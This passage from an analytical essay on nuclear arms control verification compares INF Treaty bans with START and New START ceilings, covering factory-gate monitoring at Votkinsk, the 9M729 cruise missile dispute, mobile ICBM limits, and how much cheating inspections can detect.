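Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' warning that a team was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

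The Soviet side at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles it showed them. The United States insisted that inspectors also be allowed to look for undeclared missiles. It prevailed, but inspectors could search only the declared sites.

American teams made 129 inspections in the first two months and Soviet teams made 31, and the results generally confirmed the data. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The National Security Archive divides the Soviet total into 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the American total into 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range.

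Between November 1987 and July 1988, before the inspections began, the declared Soviet total rose from 1,836 missiles to 1,846 and the American total fell from 859 to 846. The changes made little difference because both sides had to destroy every missile they declared. Under a ceiling, the two sides might have argued over whether the ten additional missiles put the Soviet Union above its limit.

The treaty did contain temporary ceilings, though. After 29 months, each side's remaining intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads in total, and the last of these missiles had to be eliminated within three years of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors therefore had to keep count of the missiles still allowed before they could check that none were left, which accounts for some of the treaty's elaborate inspections.

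The yearly quota of short-notice inspections fell from 20 to 15 when the three-year elimination period ended, and it fell again five years later. The first cut is what one would expect if zero were easier to verify, but the rule did not change before the second. The negotiators may have expected to need fewer inspections over time.

### How much of this was due to zero?

The final treaty was far more intrusive than the arms agreements before it. The Los Angeles Times predicted that the text would run to about 200 pages, while the 1972 agreements had covered missile defences in six typewritten pages and offensive weapons in one and a half. American officials attributed most of the length to their effort to make verification completely reliable. The treaty's intrusiveness does not count against the argument for bans, because the fair comparison is with the terms the American government wanted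 for a ceiling on the same missiles a few months earlier, not with the 1972 agreements.

The changes from the March terms were limited. The treaty kept data exchanges, inspections of missile destruction and short-notice visits to declared sites. It banned flight tests instead of monitoring them, reduced continuous monitoring to one plant in each country, and dropped suspect-site inspections.

An earlier American proposal also suggests that much of the March list did not depend on the ceiling. In February 1986 the United States had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles worldwide by the end of 1989. The ACDA history lists the plan's verification measures: designated locations, data exchanges, on-site inspection and the broadcast of flight-test measurements. These closely resemble the terms for 100 warheads a year later. But the 1986 plan would have set several ceilings on the way to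 zero, which may be why it needed similar measures.

Politics also complicates the comparison. In the National Security Archive's summaries, the Soviet leaders' reasons for moving towards an agreement have little to do with verification. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, argued in February 1987 that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also wanted to offset the bad publicity from the Soviet return to nuclear testing. On 9 July, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that accepting double zero would "deliver a blow" to the plan for Pershing IBs in West Germany. Glitman emphasised Asia, having told his Soviet counterpart that Gorbachev could hardly seek better relations with Asian countries while keeping 100 warheads aimed at them and none at Europe.

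Soviet and American accounts disagree about who wanted zero that spring. American officials remembered pressing for it in Moscow in April, but Shevardnadze told the Politburo on 16 April that the Americans wanted to keep the 100 warheads and opposed a global zero.

Other things changed when the talks moved from 100 warheads to zero, which weakens the comparison because it is hard to say which change removed a given inspection. The thaw that led to zero also made the Soviet Union more open to inspectors, and that made the United States more worried about receiving them. The treaty also came to cover shorter-range missiles, and the two sides agreed on a faster timetable.

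Moving to zero made it possible to ban missile production and testing. Neither side would have agreed to stop making and testing missiles that it meant to keep, whatever the political climate. The bans removed the need to count new missiles and analyse legal flight tests. The evidence that zero also led to the decision to drop suspect-site inspections is weak, because the United States had strong reasons of its own to drop them.

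The 100-warhead treaty never came into force, so nobody can compare how well the two sets of rules would have caught cheating. The destruction of 2,692 missiles shows only that both countries eliminated what they had declared. The violation that the United States later alleged involved a new Russian missile, the 9M729.

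## Why did the INF ban still need inspectors at a factory gate?

Any ban has to distinguish what it prohibits from what it allows. The INF Treaty still allowed the parties to build some missiles and rockets that closely resembled banned ones, so inspectors could not rely on sight alone and had to take measurements.

### Two missiles with similar first stages

The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union planned to keep producing. The same plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled both. An inspector could not easily tell the two missiles' first stages (rocket sections with their own motors) apart by eye. In October 1987 the Soviet side told the Americans that these stages were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable."

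This revived the American case for monitoring factory gates, which had seemed unnecessary since the move to zero. According to the ACDA history that Staples circulated, the worry was that the plant might use SS-25 first stages to build SS-20s. The Soviets themselves proposed addressing this by stationing an American team at the Votkinsk gate.

Joseph Harahan's official history of the US inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), describes how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. Their canisters were similar in size and weight and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

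The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library, allowed each side to build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage did. Inspectors therefore had to measure the second stage.

The right to monitor a factory gate also depended on continued assembly of a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. After the treaty's second year, the right would lapse if neither country assembled such a missile for 12 months in a row, and it would return if assembly resumed. If the Soviet Union had stopped making the SS-25, gate monitoring would have ended while the ban on the SS-20 continued.

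The United States made no missile of this kind, but for reciprocity, Soviet inspectors monitored a gate at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had produced rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987.

SS-25 bases posed the same problem as the factory, since the Soviet Union could have hidden an SS-20 among the SS-25s. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles. The Soviets had six hours to do this and had to leave everything in view of satellites until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted three years at most.

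### How the gate worked

American inspectors started work at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Up to 30 of them lived outside the plant, which they could not enter. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched every road vehicle and railcar that came out, day and night. Even the team's nurse, Phyllis Sanders, worked 12-hour shifts watching the traffic.

If a railcar was large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20, the inspectors measured it and the canister inside. They could not identify the missile from these measurements alone, so the treaty let them choose a canister to be opened up to eight times a year. They could also X-ray the railcar with CargoScan, a machine the size of a building, and read the length and diameter of the missile's second stage from the image.

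Opening eight canisters a year was a deterrent, but inspectors could easily miss a violation. Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and five of them held SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. With CargoScan, they could examine all 80. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until CargoScan began running in March 1990, almost two years after the treaty came into force.

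Inspections at Magna were simpler. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The first stage of a Pershing II was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, and the Americans had to declare any vehicle big enough to carry one and send it out along a special road. Soviet inspectors measured the cargo there with a tape and a fixed rod, and chose not to install an X-ray machine. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length that triggered these checks to 3.25 metres.

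### The dispute of March 1990

By February 1990 the Americans had tested CargoScan and declared it ready. Soviet officials disagreed, raising questions about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design.

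On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where it stayed for eight days while their governments argued. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards putting their rifles on the floor and playing catch with the inspectors. The factory faced fines for late delivery, which its officials put at $27,000.

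On 9 March the plant's officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander asked them to open the canister first, and they did. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. Two more railcars left that day after manual inspection but without a scan. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. CargoScan was in use by the end of the month. According to Lifflander, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

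Neither account mentions any evidence that a railcar held an SS-20. The two sides were arguing over how much of a legal missile's design the Soviet Union had to reveal to prove that the missile was legal. The X-rays were needed only because that missile looked like the SS-20.

### Thirty-five launchers inside the ban

The treaty also had to distinguish missiles from research rockets. The United States wanted to keep booster rockets that it considered critical to its work on missile defence. Some of them could fly as far as a banned missile, so it also wanted to stop either side from maintaining a missile force by calling it research.

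The resulting exemption covered only boosters that were built from existing types of stages, with none from the banned missiles, and were used to test objects other than the boosters themselves. The owner had to give ten days' notice of a launch. Launchers had to be fixed, above ground and at listed research sites, and neither side could have more than 35 at once.

This put a small numerical ceiling inside the ban. Someone who saw a booster on its launcher could not tell whether it was a violation without also knowing what the rocket was for, what its stages were and how many other launchers existed. The treaty closed the research sites to inspectors, so the parties relied mostly on satellites, which could at least count fixed launchers in the open. Podvig and Woolf report that from about 2000 Russia complained that the United States was using intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile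 defence tests. The United States denied that this broke the treaty.

### A limit of 500 kilometres

The dispute that ended the treaty was about a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft. The treaty allowed cruise missiles of any range on ships and aircraft, but a ground-launched one became illegal once its range reached 500 km, so checking compliance meant measuring the missile's range.

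The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, which other countries can often observe. It defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, a definition Podvig and Woolf call "rather vague." A test flight may not reveal that distance, because the operator can end the flight with fuel still in the tank.

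The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014, but it did not identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017 or describe the alleged violation until November 2018. That month, Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it also allowed short flights from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

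According to Coats, the 9M729 also closely resembled other cruise missiles that the same design bureau was developing, and Russia tested permitted missiles from the same site. Russia probably expected the permitted missiles to provide cover for the 9M729.

Russia replied that it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a banned range. According to Podvig and Woolf, it apparently maintained that the missile on the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. The question was then whether both sets of tests used the same type of missile. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that they did. The United States shared it with some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion, but never released it to Russia or the public.

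Russia argued that the ban also covered some American systems. It said armed drones counted as banned cruise missiles, and it objected to missile defence sites on land, which used a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles when installed on ships. The United States rejected both claims.

### Why showing the missile settled nothing

On 23 January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729's launcher and container to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. American officials stayed away, according to a source quoted in TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. The Russian general in charge, Mikhail Matveyevsky, said the missile could fly 480 km, 10 km less than the older, undisputed 9M728.

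Pavel Podvig examined the details on his website the same day, in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019). The new missile was 53 centimetres longer than the old one, which Russia attributed to a larger warhead and a different guidance system. A diagram showed an almost identical engine and fuel tank in both. Matveyevsky also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site from 2008 to 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit. Podvig thought this was a strong claim and that the United States should say plainly whether it was false. But the Russian table of tests left out naval missiles, so it was unclear whether the claim covered the flights that mattered most.

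The visitors had seen a tube and a drawing. Opening the tube would have helped less than it did at Votkinsk, where inspectors could count the stages. A cruise missile's range depends on how much fuel it carries, how fast the engine burns it and how much the missile weighs. To check a claimed range of 480 km against the 500 km limit, inspectors would have had to measure all of these accurately, or watch a flight until the fuel ran out. They would also have needed to know that the missile they were shown matched the ones in service.

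A distinguishing mark would not have settled the dispute over the 9M729 either, because both sides eventually agreed on which missile they meant and disagreed about how far it could fly. Marks help inspectors tell similar missiles apart. In 2007 Russia introduced an intercontinental missile, the RS-24, that was essentially identical to an existing one, although the START treaty normally required a new type to look different. The two governments agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors would know which type they were looking at.

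### What the end of inspections changed

Under the treaty's terms, the right to inspect expired in May 2001. After that, each side had only its national technical means and other intelligence. Blair and Schwartz, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, think the treaty might have been more likely to survive with permanent inspections. They argue that Russia would have found it harder to deny a violation if inspectors had confirmed it.

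They are probably right that inspectors' evidence would have been easier to publish. Publishing intelligence can expose its source, and Coats accused Russia of demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile. But extending the old inspections would not have produced much evidence about the 9M729. The inspectors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles, and the short-notice visits were to sites that had held the missiles of the 1980s. By Podvig's reading, the launch site where the disputed tests probably took place was one of the research sites listed in the treaty, which had always been closed to inspectors. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the treaty's procedures suited the elimination of existing missiles but were not designed to check the characteristics of new ones.

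Inspectors would have needed new rights, such as the right to examine new cruise missiles and attend their tests. Without those rights, the United States could still detect the missile, but it could not prove its case in public.

### After the treaty

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia then said it would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges unless the United States did so within reach of Russia, although Western governments said some 9M729s were already deployed. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile at Ukraine, the Oreshnik, which the treaty would also have banned.

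On 4 August 2025 Russia announced it would no longer observe its moratorium, citing American missile activity in Denmark, the Philippines and Australia. The president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia "no longer considers itself bound by anything." Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms control negotiator quoted in The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?*, thought the announcement was unnecessary because the Oreshnik launch had already made Russia's position clear.

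The best public evidence about the 9M729's range has come from the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told Reuters, in *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), that Russia had fired the missile 23 times since that August. One strike, on 5 October, hit Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv more than 600 km from Russian territory, and left fragments marked 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors say the missile flew over 1,200 km. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that in February 2026 two sets of outside analysts examined photographs of debris from several strikes and concluded that it very probably came from 9M729s.

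A missile with a range of 480 km could not have reached Lapaiivka from Russia. The strike came six years after the treaty ended, and Russia may have modified the design after 2019, so the strike does not prove what the missile could do while the treaty was in force. But it makes the American account much more likely.

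## Why did negotiators sometimes choose a ceiling anyway?

In the INF talks, negotiators moved from a ceiling to a ban. In the parallel START talks on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States first proposed banning mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which travel on trucks or trains, but later accepted a ceiling on them. American officials had expected such a ceiling to be hard to verify, so they then had to work out how to check it.

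### The case for banning missiles that move

On 30 October 1985 Reagan told his negotiators in Geneva to propose a ban on all mobile ICBMs. His directive, The White House's *The U.S. Position* (1985), justified the ban by saying that it was becoming harder to verify how many of these missiles there were and what state they were in, and that nobody could be certain a given type carried only one warhead. The same directive proposed ceilings for most other long-range weapons, including 4,500 warheads on ballistic missiles. Missiles in fixed silos were easier to count than mobile ones.

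Officials also worried about what hidden mobile missiles could do in a war. A paper attached to Colin Powell's August 1988 memo to Reagan, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, explains why. The United States expected to destroy most Soviet silos in a nuclear exchange, so most spare missiles for silos would have nothing to launch from. Mobile launchers would probably survive, along with the portable equipment for reloading them. The Soviet Union could also build extra launchers fairly easily, store them secretly and bring them out in a crisis. Arms control specialists call such rapid expansion beyond a treaty's limits "breakout".

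The main objection to banning mobile missiles was that mobility protects them from attack. A country whose missiles sit in known silos may fear losing them to a surprise strike, which gives it a reason to fire early in a crisis. Mobile missiles reduce that pressure. *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, February 1988) quoted experts who expected mobile basing and deception to protect American forces far better. The United States planned to put its ten-warhead MX missile on trains that could disperse into ordinary rail traffic, so an attacker would have to search or bomb the whole network. A smaller missile, Midgetman, would travel by road.

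The Soviet Union was already deploying mobile missiles, the SS-25 on roads and the SS-24 on railways. A ban would have required it to scrap these new weapons, while the United States would have given up only planned ones.

### The ban as a bargaining chip

In the winter of 1986–87, Lehman advised Reagan against dropping the ban, because that would be a concession the Soviets "have not earned" (*Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)*). He suggested keeping it on the table while asking the Soviets how they would resolve American concerns about verification and stability.

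By 1988 the two governments were negotiating the details of a limit that the United States still officially opposed. At the Moscow summit that spring, they agreed on the "common elements" of a scheme for verifying road-mobile missiles.

The new Bush administration kept the ban for a while. In mid-1989, *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* recommended keeping it until Congress had acted on American mobile missiles and officials had resolved their concerns about verification. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, argued in an attached memo that the United States would lose all its leverage over Soviet inspections if it permitted mobile missiles too early. If Congress then refused to fund American ones, the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with the only mobile force, under limits nobody could verify. Cheney thought the Senate would never ratify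 such a treaty.

Others wanted no ceiling. A June 1989 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, said there was "simply no way to verify such limitations". It also doubted that American mobile missiles, which would spend most of their time on known bases, would be worth $30 billion or more.

That September James Baker, the secretary of state, announced that the administration would drop its demand for a ban once Congress funded an American mobile missile. The demand had long been an obstacle to a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*, and officials had been saying privately that the administration would drop it as soon as the missile was funded.

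The concern about verification seems to have been sincere. In 1989 Cheney still considered mobile missiles the hardest verification problem in START, and none of these documents reports a breakthrough that made them easy to count. But the United States could not ban a weapon it intended to build, and it based the ceiling on its own deployment plans too. The paper attached to Scowcroft's note says that any limit should hold Soviet mobile missiles to the level the United States planned to deploy. Fifty MX missiles alone would have used up a limit of 500 warheads, so 800 was the lowest limit that would preserve both American programmes. The Soviet Union had proposed 1,600, and the treaty set the limit at 1,100.

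The missiles in the INF talks had been easier for the United States to give up than mobile ICBMs. Anderson and Nelson (2019) write in *The INF Treaty* that American commanders in Europe were generally satisfied with the nuclear forces they already had. Washington deployed the new missiles mainly because its European allies wanted reassurance. Mobile ICBMs, by contrast, were supposed to protect part of the American arsenal from destruction.

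The United States accepted a harder verification task to keep the option of deploying mobile missiles, but it never deployed any. President Bush cancelled both American mobile programmes within about six months of signing START in July 1991, while the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept its mobile missiles.

### How START made the limit checkable

The first step was to restrict where the missiles could go. In another memorandum with the same title, from September 1988, Powell described an American plan to keep each road-mobile missile in a restricted area of about 25 square kilometres. Perhaps 20–30% could be away at any time for training, testing or maintenance, and the owner would have to notify the other side of each movement. The Soviet side wanted to allow 50%, and to require no notification for up to three launchers from each restricted area as long as they stayed within a larger deployment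 area around it.

If a country had 300 of these missiles, the American plan would have let 60 to 90 leave their restricted areas, and the Soviet plan would have let 150 leave. The exemption from notification might have mattered more. When every trip requires notice, a satellite photo of an unannounced missile on the road shows a violation, but if some trips are exempt, the missile may be legal.

Tighter rules would also have bound American forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, opposed confining exercises to the deployment areas because troops needed to train as they would fight. Reagan overruled them. The intelligence agencies thought monitoring would improve if no more than 10% of the missiles could be out at once, but one plan for basing the Midgetman missile in the American Southwest might have needed 30%. Both sides also wanted the right to disperse all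 their missiles in a real crisis, for any length of time.

Under the final treaty, a restricted area could cover at most 5 square kilometres and hold at most ten road-mobile launchers. The deployment area around it could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England.

START also let inspectors track mobile missiles from the factory onwards. After their inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired, American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk factory gate under START and counted the missiles that came out. Each mobile missile had a unique production number, which its owner applied and reported. The owner also declared where the missile was based and gave notice when it moved. Inspectors at a base could read the number and compare it with the reported list. The numbers served the same purpose as the tags that Fetter and Garwin proposed, but were not protected against copying.

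This left the worry that a supposedly single-warhead missile might carry more. START assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, based on what the type had shown it could carry. If a type counted as ten warheads and a country had deployed 50 missiles of that type, the total was 500, and nobody had to look inside the missiles to count. To check the assigned numbers, each side had to broadcast its flight-test measurements without encryption and give the other side the recordings. The measurements helped show how heavy a load a missile could lift and how many warheads it had released.

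According to the August 1988 paper that Powell forwarded, many of the most complex provisions under discussion, including tags, factory monitoring and suspect-site inspections, existed mainly to limit spare missiles, meaning those not on launchers. A country needs some spares for testing and repairs. The United States also preferred to build all its missiles of a type in one production run and store the surplus, so it would have had to allow the Soviet Union a large stock as well. A less demanding compromise was to concentrate on the most worrying spares. Burt's later report to Baker, *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, listed a limit of 250 spare mobile ICBMs and some form of continuous factory monitoring for all mobile types. The package did not require either side to destroy missiles.

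The State Department's 2010 compliance report found that Russia had stayed within START's central limits for all 15 years of the treaty, although some disputes about Russia's other obligations were still open when the treaty expired in December 2009.

### What New START left out

New START, which followed in 2011, simplified the system:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| **Warheads on missiles** | A set number for each type | The number actually loaded |
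| **Flight-test data** | No encryption; recordings of all tests exchanged | Encryption allowed; recordings of up to five tests a year exchanged |
| **Missile factory gates** | Continuous monitoring | None |
| **Spare mobile missiles** | Numerical limit | No limit |
| **Unique identifiers** | On mobile ICBMs | On all ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |

One of the sharpest critics of these changes is Bryan Smith, who analysed the treaty's verification for the Senate Intelligence Committee before the ratification vote. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), he argues that inspectors could check the warheads on only 2–3% of Russia's missiles each year, so they could not conclude that Russia had exceeded 1,550 warheads in total if they found one missile with too many, or that it had complied if every count matched.

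Smith is right that the inspections could not establish the total, but they were more informative than he allows. Suppose a tenth of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random, and the hosts had no time to unload any, the chance of finding at least one discrepancy in a year would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

and about 88% over two years. If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, the yearly chance would be about 10%. The inspections could therefore deter widespread cheating, though a small excess would probably escape them.

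Smith also suggested, as a partial remedy, that the United States could announce that it would treat any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection as a violation of the warhead limit itself. One bad count would then be enough to accuse Russia of a breach, even though nobody knew the total.

Smith's other main criticism concerns breakout. Under New START's counting rule, a country could load one warhead on a missile built for several, keep the rest in storage and add them in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double the 400 on its ICBMs and might realistically add another 400 to 500 at sea. The treaty allowed countries to store these warheads, so even perfect inspections would not have solved the problem. Smith thinks this made cheating less attractive,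 since Russia could prepare to exceed the limit without breaking it.

Dropping factory monitoring weakened verification. Russia could build and store any number of mobile missiles, and the United States had no reliable way to count new launchers. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, defended the decision partly on cost. Yet monitoring the two INF factories had cost the United States only $12.4 million a year, according to 1991 Pentagon testimony that Smith cites. Gottemoeller also pointed out that monitors at the Votkinsk gate would not have caught the 9M729. Smith replies that the monitors' job was to count missiles at declared factories, while satellites and other intelligence were used to look for secret ones.

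Smith concedes that Russia appeared to have complied with New START, but adds that successfully hidden violations would not be found. He still recommends that any future treaty ban mobile ICBMs, to remove "a class of major verification risk". Reagan had first proposed such a ban 35 years earlier. If the other side refuses, Smith would bring back START's factory monitoring and its limit on spares, and make the deployment areas much smaller.

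### How the inspections ended

Under New START, each side made up to 18 inspections a year until the COVID-19 pandemic. The two governments then halted inspections and never resumed them, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test recordings, and the United States responded in kind. By the end, some people called it a "zombie" treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

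New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side has to show the other that it is doing so.

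Nothing had replaced the treaty by December 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). After the summit, the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

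The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that any of the three countries will admit the others' inspectors soon. It points to a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which countries would agree to let national or commercial satellites monitor their forces. This would let satellites count bombers and launchers, including mobile ones, but not the warheads inside a missile.

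### Do bans break where ceilings bend?

Blair and Schwartz accept that bans are easier to verify but prefer limits because governments' needs change. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they give the INF Treaty as an example. NATO expanded eastwards, while Russia lost the territory from which its short-range missiles could have reached important targets in western Europe. China, which had never joined the treaty, built a missile force of which about 95% would have violated it. Blair and Schwartz think the treaty might have had a better chance if it had allowed Russia and the United States a limited number of the missiles it banned.

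Anderson and Nelson similarly call the treaty "wildly successful in its time yet wholly inflexible" when conditions changed. When it came into force, few countries besides the superpowers had effective missiles of these ranges, but by 2017 six countries had deployed intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Russia raised the possibility of leaving in 2005, and in 2007 it joined the United States in inviting other countries to accept the same ban. China and the others were uninterested or opposed, and Russia then chose to break the treaty in secret.

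It is hard to say whether a ceiling would have prevented this. Russia could have built some missiles legally, but its neighbours would still have had no limit. If Russia had wanted more missiles than the ceiling allowed, it would have had the same reason to cheat, and the United States would have had to count mobile launchers years after its right to inspect had lapsed.

China's growing arsenal also helped end New START, which had a ceiling. When the treaty expired, American officials said that a future agreement had to address Chinese weapons and the Russian ones that New START had left out. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, while START and New START lasted 15 each. The comparison is rough because only the two ceilings had expiry dates, but it gives no sign that ceilings last longer. Governments let New START lapse in 2026 without renegotiating it, although Blair and Schwartz see an expiry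 date as a way to adapt, since governments can renegotiate when a treaty lapses.

Ceilings also cause disputes, like the unresolved one over Russia's warheads in 2024. And governments may treat a limit as an entitlement. In 1989 the Americans wanted a ceiling high enough for everything they planned to build, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia later planned their new forces around the levels that New START allowed. Such a ceiling still prevents a larger build-up, but it may not reduce anything.

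A ban can also include procedures for adapting to change. Blair and Schwartz propose a clause that would let any party demand renegotiation when circumstances change, and would end the treaty automatically if the talks failed. Anderson and Nelson likewise want future agreements to have better procedures for review and for resolving disputes. The argument that bans are too rigid is most convincing when a government already expects to need the weapon, as the United States did with mobile missiles in 1989.

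In START, ease of verification mattered less than protecting missiles from attack, keeping pace with Soviet deployments and getting money from Congress. The two governments offset much of the difficulty of verification by restricting where the missiles could go and telling each other when they moved. But these measures depended on continued cooperation, and under New START the notices stopped in 2023.

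## Does zero demand more certainty than a ceiling?

Suppose two rival countries may each keep 1,500 nuclear warheads, and one secretly keeps ten more. Its arsenal is 0.7% over the limit, and the other country can still retaliate with whatever survives of its own 1,500. Now suppose both have agreed to keep none, and one secretly keeps ten. It is then the only one with nuclear weapons, and it might be able to dictate terms to the other.

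A critic of zero can therefore accept that a breach is easier to recognise under a ban and still deny that the ban is easier to verify. A ban raises the chance that inspectors detect a breach of a given size, but it may also require them to detect smaller breaches.

The earlier example of 200 possible sites gives an idea of the cost. Under the same assumptions, inspectors need this many random visits for a 90% chance of finding at least one illegal missile:

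| Illegal missiles | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8 |
| 10 | 41 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 1 | 180 |

Suppose the missiles allowed under a ceiling carry copy-proof tags, and only an excess of 50 would be dangerous. Eight visits are then enough. If as few as ten missiles would be dangerous under a ban, inspectors need 41 visits. The ban is then harder to verify, even though a single sighting of an illegal missile proves a breach under either rule. Without tags, the ban would probably still be easier to verify, because inspectors could not tell an illegal missile from a legal one under the ceiling.

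### How much cheating a country can tolerate

In 1988 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty had to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Fetter and Oelrich, in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, call this more realistic than trying to catch every violation. Under Nitze's standard, the size of a tolerable violation depends partly on how quickly the other side can react.

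*Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a Carnegie Endowment study by George Perkovich and James Acton, gives a threshold of about 50 missiles for the SS-20, or up to 150 warheads at three per missile. The legal limit was zero, but the United States put only enough effort into inspections to assure itself that fewer than 50 missiles were left. To be equally sure that none were left, it would have needed more inspections and more money.

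The United States could accept this because the Soviet Union kept its strategic missiles. Stephen Sestanovich, a former Reagan administration expert on the Soviet Union, told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that other Soviet weapons could hit every target the SS-20 could. Ralph Earle, President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, said that the Soviet Union had aimed some intercontinental missiles at Europe before it had the SS-20, and could do so again. A few dozen hidden SS-20s would have added little to that threat.

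Moving from 100 warheads to zero under the INF Treaty probably made little difference to how many hidden missiles the United States could tolerate, because it and the Soviet Union still had thousands of other warheads. Perkovich and Acton think verification would have had to be stricter if the two countries had kept fewer of these.

### The 6,001st warhead

Ceilings also depend on tolerating small violations. When the two governments were planning a limit of about 6,000 strategic warheads each, John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American team that negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, told the Los Angeles Times that making sure neither side had 6,001 would require almost impossibly cumbersome procedures. His solution was a tacit understanding, as in earlier treaties, that each side could detect gross violations and that small ones had no military significance.

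The newspaper doubted this was politically possible. Every Republican presidential candidate except George Bush had already said that even the INF Treaty might not be verifiable. Krass had warned in his SIPRI book that a standard treating all violations as equally important could not survive the political tensions it helped to create.

A ban may make such tolerance harder. One extra warhead among 6,000 is militarily trivial and hard to prove, so governments can easily overlook it. A hidden SS-20 would have been just as trivial, but finding it would have clearly proved that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

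### Hiding a few warheads

The INF Treaty's ban demanded less certainty because both sides kept other nuclear weapons, which complete nuclear disarmament would remove. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that as countries came closer to zero, smaller hidden stocks would become militarily significant. Inspections would have to become more demanding as arsenals shrank.

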